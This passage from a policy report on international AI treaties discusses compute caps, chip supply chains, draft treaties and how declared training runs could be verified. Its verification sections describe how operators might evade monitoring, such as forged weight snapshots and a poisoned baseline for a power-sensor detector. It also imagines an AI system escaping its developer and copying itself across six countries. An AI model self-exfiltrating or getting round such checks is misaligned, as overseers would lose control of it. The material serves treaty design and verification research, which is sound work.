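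Common standards benefit more from having many states take part. If one country requires tests above a certain threshold and its neighbour doesn't, a company can do the risky work in the neighbouring country. The governments of a few large markets could discourage this by barring models from developers that skipped the tests, so the United States, China and the European Union might be enough to start a standard that others would follow.

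Some would leave the European Union out as well. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a standard that Washington and Beijing agreed on would apply to most frontier models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* notes that large standard-setting bodies also attract governments and companies that want rules to suit themselves, and Camp and Bachman find that the United States and China disagree about what role the United Nations should have. But the standard would bind companies in other countries only if their governments wrote it into law, and those governments are more likely to do that if they helped draft it.

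### Limits on training runs

The number of states that must join a training limit depends on how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. Few governments outside the United States and China could repeat a run the size of Grok 4's, which needs about 56,000 H100 chips for 100 days. If those two countries agreed to a cap and each also applied it to its own companies' data centres abroad, it would therefore cover nearly every run of that size.

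If better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same abilities by two-thirds each year, the run would take about 700 chips after four years and fewer than 80 after six. Real training runs use chips at well below full speed, so the true numbers would be perhaps two or three times higher, but many universities could still afford that many chips. The two states could still easily keep to a fixed limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the limit would no longer prevent the danger.

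Existing proposals imply treaties with very different memberships. The loosest limit in *How to Catch a GPU* is 10²⁷ FLOP. A training run of that size would need about 110,000 H100s for 100 days, so the limit would directly restrict developers in only two countries. The strictest limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, which would need about 110 H100s for the same period. This limit would affect almost any country with a modern data centre, and would cost more to enforce because more people could break it.

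*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives a reason to involve many states before the danger spreads widely, because it shows how long they can take to agree on inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, opened in 1957, but its members agreed on a model for inspections only in the early 1970s. If the computation needed for a dangerous model only halved each year, the requirement would fall from 56,000 chips to about seven in thirteen years.

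The argument for limiting a treaty to the United States and China is that they would bear almost the whole burden, and each additional government could delay the text. The two might also be able to restrain smaller countries by controlling the supply of chips, without asking those countries to accept a limit. For now, even two willing parties would be hard to find. At the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

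### Chips and the machines that make them

No country makes the most advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia and other American companies design them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins each processor to its memory. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuits. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials in the United States supply other chipmaking tools.

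The AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main group of nuclear exporters, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A chip agreement would therefore need only a few governments, but almost any of them could undermine it by refusing to join.

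A treaty between the United States and China could oblige the United States to control Nvidia, Micron and Applied Materials, and China to control SMIC, its biggest chipmaker. It would create no duties for the other four jurisdictions, so it could not stop TSMC from taking orders or ASML from shipping machines.

The United States could also reach these companies through its own law. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in Congress in April 2026, that would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they refused, American officials could extend their jurisdiction to foreign machines that contain American technology. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, by December the allies' deadline was eight months and Congress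 was deciding whether to attach the bill to the annual defence law. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) find that governments fight much of the contest over chips through their own regulations and statutes. A treaty among five states may be unnecessary if one state's law can reach the whole supply chain.

Imposing controls without other states' consent creates problems, though. The Dutch government and the European Commission both want Congress to drop the bill. "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," said the Dutch trade minister, referring to the town where ASML has its headquarters. China supplied 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Under Chinese decrees, a foreign company also risks severe punishment if it abandons a contract because of another country's sanctions, so ASML could break Chinese law by obeying American law. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best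 bargaining chip* (2026) warns that countries acting alone leave gaps between their rules, where circumvention tends to happen.

China's own factories are a growing gap. By one estimate they have at least 340 deep-ultraviolet machines, an older type that SMIC uses to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950. Industry insiders think only about 40% of the chips work, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC must process about twice as much silicon for each good one. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, and Bessent told CNBC this was because they were trying to build their own supply, according to The Straits Times.

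Five suppliers can therefore slow China down, but accounting for every chip would require China to join them. That matters for a mutual limit on training runs, because American officials would want to count Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

Taiwan's position makes a six-party treaty awkward. China claims the island as its territory, and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so Beijing would probably refuse to sign an ordinary treaty alongside Taiwan. Taiwan could instead join as a separate customs territory, as it did in 2002 when it entered the World Trade Organization, to which China also belongs. Alternatively, it could apply the same controls through its own law.

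Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that an international agency had found to be following its safety rules. A country that lost access could regain it by complying. Losing access would matter because chips age quickly, and a developer that cannot buy each new generation falls behind. He expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, at least at first.

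Such an agreement would have few founding members but would be multilateral in Ruggie's sense, because it would apply the same rule to every buyer. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it, as many countries resent the division between nuclear powers and other states. Dennis and colleagues rate the benefits of internationalising chip distribution as lower or mixed. That rating fits a supplier group better than a universal treaty, because a country that neither makes nor buys advanced chips would add little.

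### Keeping model weights in safe hands

A government has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its companies' model weights. Belfield describes a RAND scale of five security levels. A developer at the third level would probably defeat criminal gangs, and one at the fifth could resist a leading state's spies. In 2024 no company had reached the third level. A common standard could specify the security level required for a model of a given ability. It would reveal little about how each company meets that level, which is important because the most likely thieves include the intelligence services of the other parties to the treaty.

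A commitment not to publish the weights of dangerous models would soon need many states, because a single developer could undo everyone else's restraint. The United States and China could prevent most dangerous releases today, since they host the developers of nearly all the strongest open-weight models. But developers elsewhere may be only months behind, and a company that wanted to publish could move to another country.

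A rule that only one of the two states adopted might simply shift users to the other's models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) suggests that this shift may have begun when the US government used its export laws to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. The order may have pushed governments and companies abroad to look at Chinese open models. Countries without frontier developers also value open weights as a cheap source of advanced AI, and many would want something in return for giving them up. This commitment therefore needs general rules, even though two states could do most of the early work.

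### Emergency help and shared benefits

Suppose an AI system escaped its developer's control and copied itself onto rented computers in six countries. The developer's government could not switch off every copy without help from the other five governments. Because nobody knows in advance which countries those would be, a multilateral commitment to help suits this problem better than a set of bilateral ones. A second nuclear safety convention adopted in 1986 offers a model. Under it, a state that has an accident can ask any other party for assistance, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and parties tell the agency which experts and equipment they could offer.

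Close allies might still help each other faster, because a government dealing with an accident at a secret facility would rather admit engineers from one trusted partner than a team assembled by an international agency. Promises of help between allies could supplement the general one.

One donor and one recipient are enough to share the benefits of AI. A donor that deals directly with each country can choose what to offer. Offering access to computing power over the internet is safer than supplying chips because the donor can withdraw it. The argument for common terms is that they give every country the same reason to accept safety rules. Belfield's proposed agency would both promote access to AI and check safeguards, a dual mandate like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2024 a French government commission recommended a €500 million international fund for public-interest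 AI and a scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries.

### Where governments agree, and who could negotiate

Official positions on some of these subjects are already close. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds four concerns in the policies of many countries: cyberattacks on vital systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. South Korea's AI law, a Chinese standards committee and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress use a reference point near 10²⁶ FLOP to identify the most powerful models. The commentary suggests an international standard of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and a window of about 72 hours for reporting serious incidents.

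Testing before deployment has the widest support. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework requires tests for extreme risks, and the EU's AI Act requires evaluations.

The measures differ more in their details. The American scheme is optional, and the Shanghai framework comes from a laboratory, not a legislature. The European threshold is a tenth of the lower end of the proposed band. New York's law requires incident reports within 72 hours, but California's allows 15 days. These measures also all concern scrutiny, whereas the strictest proposed treaty would ban training runs a hundred times smaller than the smallest that South Korea or China examines closely. Governments are therefore much closer to common standards and reporting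 rules than to a cap.

The United States and China also lack suitable offices to carry out what they agree. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test frontier models have little power and the agencies in charge cannot test them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most testing experience, but it works through voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. The White House pushed out the center's new head after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations temporarily. The Treasury leads the talks with China with a small staff and no history of working on AI.

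China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network that does not test models itself, though some of its member institutions do. The foreign ministry can negotiate, but it cannot direct the internet regulator, the economic planners or the military. Chinese researchers say they need access to a model to assess its safety, but officials in Washington can easily interpret a request for access as an attempt to obtain American technology.

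Without government offices that can supply test results and order developers to comply, exchanging tests and limiting training runs would suffer most. Incident alerts would suffer least, because they require little more than a staffed office with the authority to call its counterpart. Asia Society expects the next year or two to bring several narrow arrangements, beginning with risks that both the US and Chinese governments recognise, and thinks nuclear and biological misuse could be the easiest subjects for technical exchange. Neither government wants a third party to acquire such weapons, and the US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024. An international agency created by a multilateral treaty would also need offices in Washington and Beijing with these powers.

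## Should an agreement start with two states or with many?

Draft AI treaties differ on which states should join first. Some start with the United States and China, others with American allies or with any two governments willing to ratify. The order matters because the first members usually write the rules on voting, admission and withdrawal that later members have to accept.

### A coalition led by two states

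The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to lead to catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) would ban large training runs and some AI research, and bring nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later.

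An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first and possibly only members. The council would act only when all its members agree, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that tracks chips and monitors training. The council could invite other parties to join a debate and see sensitive information, but they would have no vote. They could also suggest amendments, which the council could reject.

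An amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees on it. By default under the Vienna Convention, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Under this draft, however, the United States and China could change Japan's obligations over its objection, and Japan's only remedy would be to leave the agreement.

The two powers could also block individual projects. Before anyone in a member country could start a medium-sized training run, American and Chinese inspectors would have to visit the site and approve the run in writing. Either power could refuse a Brazilian university because of a quarrel with the other that had nothing to do with Brazil. In return, council members alone would pay the coalition's regular budget. The draft is only partly multilateral in Ruggie's sense, because its limits on training apply to every party alike but its voting rules name two states.

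States outside the coalition would fare worse than members. Under the draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales to non-parties would be refused by default. Non-parties would also need the coalition's authorisation to buy other advanced chips, including ordinary phone processors. They could still rent AI chips in member countries, under monitoring. If a non-party tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its facilities.

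The rules for chip-making machines are stricter still. The council would have to approve each transfer, even between members, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

Under the draft, a party may leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making machines or make them permanently unusable. The commentary concedes that these demands go beyond the withdrawal rules readily found in earlier treaties. The demands might be enforceable against a small country that depends on imported chips, but it is hard to see how anyone would make the United States or China comply.

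None of the draft's 15 articles covers how a new state joins. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can accede to an existing treaty only if the treaty allows it or the parties agree, so the first members could admit or refuse each applicant as they liked. This fits poorly with the draft's aim of worldwide membership, but one extra clause would fix it.

An earlier, closely related draft gave the two powers much less control. It appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders. The draft's *Article III* gave every party one vote in a yearly conference and set up a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council had seats, and the conference elected the other ten members, taking regional balance into account. Most decisions needed only a majority, so the elected members could outvote the permanent ones, and neither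 the United States nor China had a veto. *Article XV* already set the notice period at 12 months.

The November text defends the smaller council on the grounds that an agreement can adapt faster when fewer governments have to approve changes. It also argues that decision-making should reflect who leads in AI.

### Other ways to begin

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which developers could continue development above a compute threshold only while auditors found the risks acceptable. If the parties' AI safety institutes judged a model too dangerous, governments would have to pause its development. The treaty would need both the United States and China as members to work, but the proposal has no rules on voting or withdrawal. If the British institute thought an American model too dangerous and the American institute disagreed, the treaty would not determine whose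 judgment counted.

The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is the most open design. Any state could sign, and the treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification. Two countries without a frontier developer could therefore bring it into force, but it would then restrain no frontier developer. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, but the draft has no voting rule. A state could leave on six months' notice. The treaty includes no trade penalties for non-members, and it commits members only to work in good faith on arrangements for sharing the benefits of safe AI.

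*Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, suggests starting with one country. The first government to adopt a national cap would draft the international treaty. The paper proposes that the United States and Britain lead, but neither has adopted a cap.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies on trade instead. It proposes an organisation that would check how each country regulates its AI companies and certify the countries that do so properly. Certified countries would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. A country might have to enforce these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Governments normally prefer to leave costly sanctions to others, but under this requirement a government that did so would risk losing its own access to certified countries' markets.

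The plan covered only civilian AI and was written at a more hopeful time. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones for the organisation, with agreement on its structure within six months. The Bletchley summit, held a few months later, created no such organisation. Their advice on sequence has held up better. They recommended broad talks with input from every UN member while a smaller group started work. If the broad talks stalled, the small group could go ahead, and that prospect might encourage the others to agree.

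Belfield would start with American allies. The agency behind his Secure Chips Agreement would grow out of the existing network of safety institutes. He also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs in a joint project, whose final phase is "Agreements with adversaries". He accepts that building these institutions may take years or decades. This delay is a serious weakness, because the threat of losing American chips will matter less to China as its own chips improve.

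Finke's proposed agreement between NATO's members and China would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. If unanimity is too hard to reach, the treaty could require approval from only a named subset of members.

| Draft | First members | What brings others in | Non-parties | Who decides | Leaving |
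|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | US and China | Access to chips, security, sanctions | Few chip sales, force as a last resort | US and China, unanimously | 12 months' notice and loss of AI hardware |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Must include US and China | Trade and shared benefits | No rule | No voting rule | No rule |
| Miotti | Any two states | Shared benefits | No trade penalties | Yearly conference, no voting rule | 6 months' notice |
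| Trager and colleagues | Small group alongside wider talks | Market access, help with monitoring | Import bans, possible chip controls | Board with frontier and other states | Loss of market access |
| Belfield | US allies | Advanced chips | No advanced chips | Allies, at first | Loss of chip imports |
| Finke | NATO members and China | Pressure from members | Pressure to sign | All parties, or a named subset | 4 months' notice |

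### How easily should a state be able to leave?

Finke's four-month notice period is roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. He imagines a country outside the treaty acquiring enough chips to catch up and starting to build. A member that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time the outsider finished. Under MIRI's rule, the member would have to wait three times as long and would have lost its hardware by then.

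Finke includes a right to withdraw largely because he expects some capable states to stay outside, and would drop it if none did. As more of these states join, members have less reason to insist on a quick way out. A treaty that started with two states might therefore need an easy exit at first, and its members could make leaving harder as others joined.

A withdrawal rule that is too strict could also keep states from joining, or lead them to cheat instead of leaving openly. Notice periods in arms treaties have ranged from three months in New START to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. A state can also leave in practice even if other members dispute its exit. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and has since tested nuclear weapons, although many members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

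### The case for two states first

Two governments can usually agree on a text sooner than 50 can, and can amend it sooner when the technology changes. In MIRI's draft agreement, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A conference of all the parties might not meet within that time.

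Starting with two states also makes sense while so few can carry out a frontier training run. Adding India, for example, would do little this year to prevent such a run, but its delegates could delay the negotiations.

To agree on inspections, American and Chinese officials would also have to discuss secrets, including where their data centres are and what their most capable models can do. Trager and colleagues warn that states might use a monitoring organisation to get hold of frontier developers' technology. Each additional government with access to sensitive reports could leak them, including to terrorists or to states that reject the treaty.

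MIRI's draft describes one possible path, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other before major training runs. Other countries could begin to report in the same format. Only after that would the two governments lead negotiations on binding limits.

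By that standard, Washington and Beijing have completed parts of the early stages. They made their 2024 promise about nuclear weapons and agreed to set up an incident channel. They have not announced any exchange of confidential reports or advance notice of training runs, which would be a much better test of whether they could manage a treaty.

### The case for many from the start

MIRI does not think a deal between two states would hold for long. In its draft, MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Two states that began a treaty would have about that long to bring in the others.

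States can take decades to join a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, but France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992.

Under a two-state agreement, developers could move to a country that hasn't joined. The United States and China can regulate their own companies' data centres abroad, but they would find it harder to control a new company that former employees founded in the Gulf with local money and chips already in the country. The founders would have less reason to go there if the host government had joined at the start.

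The chip suppliers are another reason to begin with more than two states. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have to carry out much of any agreement on hardware, and might resent learning its terms from Washington. MIRI's draft suggests that Taiwan could be included without asking China to sign beside it, by accepting AI inspections on terms similar to those for its nuclear sites. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect those sites under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States.

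The number of states that negotiate an agreement can also affect its legitimacy. Trager and colleagues argue that everyone has a stake in how governments regulate AI, but some lack a meaningful say. A government that had no part in writing a rule can more easily tell its voters that the rule serves someone else. This matters because the coalition would rely on dozens of customs services and regulators to find smuggled chips.

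Starting with many states also has risks. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. It is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Large meetings also give rivals an audience. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found the two countries moving further apart at that year's international gatherings on AI.

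### Would other countries accept a duopoly?

To India or France, a treaty that started with only the United States and China could look like an agreement to divide control of the future between them. The two states would keep the largest data centres, decide who else could have chips, and judge whether another country's AI project was dangerous enough to attack. A freeze on frontier training would also preserve their lead over everyone else. India, which refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the nuclear powers kept their weapons, could make much the same complaint about AI.

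Supporters of a two-state start can reply that membership would be open and that members would share the benefits. Open accession has extended a smaller group's rules to other states before. The Council of Europe is a regional organisation, but GPPi, a research institute in Berlin, points out that states outside it can join its conventions. Canada and Japan signed its AI treaty this way.

Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives for joining an AI agreement. As a practical incentive, Trager and colleagues add that an international body could monitor companies for governments that lack the staff to do so. For a country with no hope of training a frontier model, cheap access to good models and some protection from other people's mistakes could be a fair exchange for joining.

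Open accession addresses the complaint that other countries are excluded, but not the complaint that they lack power, so it is a weaker reply for countries with ambitions of their own. Under MIRI's draft, France could join the coalition and gain access to chips, but it would still have no vote. It would also depend on the continued goodwill of two governments, either of which could block an exemption for a French medical model.

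Weighted voting would not easily solve this. If votes followed computing capacity, the United States would have about seven times as many as China on Epoch AI's estimates, and China would not accept that. With one vote per state, the two countries that had to make almost all the sacrifices could be outvoted by countries that made none. A treaty would probably have to give the United States and China equal vetoes for both to join, but it could reserve those vetoes for changes to the training limits and let an elected council decide on the budget, shared benefits and permission for medium-sized projects.

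### A small core inside a broad treaty

A treaty can have many members while a few do most of the bargaining, which makes the choice between two states and many less stark. *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992), by the political scientist Miles Kahler, argues that the institutions governments built after the Second World War dealt with many of the problems of large numbers through cooperation among a few great powers within a broad membership. In trade talks, for example, a country usually bargained over a tariff with the main supplier of the product, and the most-favoured-nation rule then extended the result to every member. The International Monetary Fund admitted nearly any state that accepted its rules, but gave more votes to those that paid in more.

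Kahler's finding supports a small core, but not a treaty that only the core has signed. Smaller countries in those institutions were members with rights, and the requirements for joining were light enough for most of them to meet. The core also consisted largely of American allies, who disagreed about money and tariffs but did not expect to fight one another, so the United States and China would find it harder to lead together.

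The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer precedent, because rivals led the negotiations. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to an 18-nation disarmament committee. Other governments then secured changes, including a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The treaty took effect in 1970, once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it.

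An AI treaty could follow the same order. The two leading states would negotiate the training limits and inspections in private, then bring the text to a wider group before it was final. The treaty would take effect once both states, the main chip suppliers and a modest number of others had ratified it. Each named supplier could delay it, so the list should be short. This would take longer than a two-state deal, but the two states could apply the limits to themselves in the meantime.

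### Is the dialogue already near its limit?

Every one of these plans that limits training needs the US and Chinese governments to want much more than they have agreed to so far. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that relations between them will allow much more. Finke notes that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible.

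MIRI concedes that the political will for its proposed agreement does not exist, but argues that many policies look impossible until shortly before governments adopt them, and that a near miss with a dangerous system could change minds quickly. This is a reason to have a text ready, though it doesn't show that governments would use it. A crisis could also make the two governments less willing to cooperate, especially if each blamed the other's developers.

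The sceptics' argument applies to a broad treaty too. A training limit open to every state would achieve little unless the United States and China signed it, and the Trump administration objects to new international bodies even more than to talks with China. If McGuire is right, the realistic options for now are smaller measures that do not depend on a cap, such as incident alerts between the two powers and common testing standards among willing countries.

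## Can declared training runs be verified?

Verification is how governments get evidence that others are keeping to an agreement. It is easiest at declared facilities, which are data centres that a party has reported and opened to the agreed checks. Inspectors there know where the chips are, but they still have to find out what the chips have been used for.

The difficulty of verifying a declared training run depends heavily on the compute limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, has the lowest threshold of the main drafts, with monitoring beginning at 10²² FLOP. Two other drafts have the highest, with bans beginning at 10²⁷ FLOP. In a real training run, an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its maximum. A thousand of these chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.5 million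 seconds, or about 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities, would take about five years to reach the same total.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Use in the drafts | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's monitoring begins | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ | MIRI's ban on further training of existing models | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
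| 10²⁴ | MIRI's ban on new training runs | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | Ban in one draft, licensing in two others | 50 years | 289 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | Ban in two drafts | 5,000 years | 79 years | 289 days |

A 100,000-chip data centre normally used to answer customers' questions could complete a training run that breaks MIRI's ban in a working day. Monthly inspections would probably miss this, so monitoring would have to be continuous. A forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same data centre most of a year, giving inspectors many chances to notice.

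The two drafts with the loosest bans also limit how fast a cluster, a group of linked chips, can compute. *How to Catch a GPU* gives these limits as 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at full speed. A speed limit is much easier to check because inspectors can count chips without knowing what the chips are computing. But it would also restrict harmless work, and the largest AI data centres already exceed both limits.

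### What counts as a training run?

Inspectors can estimate the size of a conventional training run from a developer's own records. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 1.7 trillion tokens of data would need about 10²⁴ FLOP.

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit this rule well. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts can take a lot of computation, and it looks much like answering customers' questions. If a treaty counted only the adjustments, a developer could leave most of the computation out of its total. MIRI's draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's weights, and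 mentions reinforcement learning by name. That should cover the attempts, but inspectors would still need to know whether a cluster producing text was serving customers or supplying a training run.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it would not count as training under MIRI's draft. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes another gap, distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's output to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold.

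MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training is meant to stop developers from greatly improving existing models. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the limit would allow a further run using up to 2.5% of the original computation. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, typically uses less than 1%, so developers could still legally make many improvements with the inspectors' approval.

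### Checking a declared facility step by step

Inspectors at a declared facility need to establish that the reported work took place, that it followed the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a cheater will look for the weakest of these three checks, so a strong check cannot make up for a weak one.

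Inspectors would begin by counting the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest comparing the count with the government's declaration and installing cameras to ensure no one removes chips. Governments could start this immediately if they granted access. Inspectors could also visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.

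The next step is to record what the cluster does. Devices called network taps can copy the data that enters and leaves the cluster through its cables. For a training run, the operator would also keep the code, the training data and regular snapshots of the model's weights.

The operator must then commit to these records so that it cannot alter them later. It can do this without revealing them by using a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing one character of the file changes the code, and finding another file with the same code is practically impossible. The operator gives the codes to the inspectors and keeps the files.

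Later, the inspectors choose some codes at random and ask for the matching records. If they choose part of a training run, they load the snapshot from the start of that part, repeat the training with the declared training code and data, and compare the result with the next snapshot. They would do this in a separate data centre that both sides trust not to leak the contents. Re-running 1% of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run would take 1,000 H100s about three days.

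The comparison may not be exact, because different chips and settings round numbers differently. If inspectors allow for small differences, a dishonest operator can try to exploit the allowance. The operator might also invent snapshots that pass without having done the training. Baker and colleagues report that researchers have developed further tests for such forgeries but have not completely solved the problem.

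Finally, the inspectors add up the chips' time to see how much is unaccounted for. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, giving 7.2 million chip-hours. If the inspectors can account for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 would be enough for about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than a third of MIRI's limit for a new training run, but similar gaps each month would add up to more than the limit within four months. Inspectors would also look for declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow, since an operator could hide a secret job by overstating how long the declared ones took.

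Random checks can catch a cheat without covering everything. If a fraction p of the records are false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsified one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre.

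But one-thousandth of a data centre with 100,000 H100s is still 100 chips, which can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. To enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would therefore have to detect discrepancies smaller than one-thousandth. To exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, an operator would have to hide about 80% of the data centre's work.

### Watching the electricity

Sensors outside the chips offer another way to detect secret work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He gave a program examples only of permitted activity (running a model or sitting idle) and had it flag anything different.

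The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted work, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

This is a strong result for a single chip running a small model. At the same rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need a way to combine or filter them. The test also used a simpler rule than most draft treaties, a ban on all training. It did not include reinforcement learning or try to distinguish a permitted training run from one that was too large.

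The method depends on the operator including only permitted work in the recording used to set the alarm level. Adding about 90 seconds of training to this 28-minute recording made the program miss one kind of hidden training completely. The program still recognised undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to watch closely while the operator made the recording.

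### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent methods, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Basic versions exist, but are probably hackable | Inspectors must trust the chips' makers |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data moving between chips | Needs research, and the strongest versions need new equipment | Inspectors must be able to read the data |
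| Power and other sensors | Sensors estimate total work, and inspectors re-run samples | Needs research, new devices and a trusted data centre | Small violations may fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Close to ready | A violator may involve only a few loyal people |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Close to ready | Staff may lie convincingly |
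| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |

In principle, any one layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself. The layers also protect one another. To tamper with thousands of chips, for example, a government would need engineers to design the change and others to carry it out, and any of them might reveal it.

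Methods that rely on people are the most practical for now, but they may weaken. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. If AI systems take over more of this work, fewer people will know enough to expose a violation. Builders and maintenance workers might still notice an unexplained cluster, but they would be less likely to know what it was training.

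Security features inside the chips could give inspectors the most detailed evidence. However, manufacturers usually put speed ahead of security, and they cannot repair many hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If existing AI chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

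### Hardware that neither side trusts

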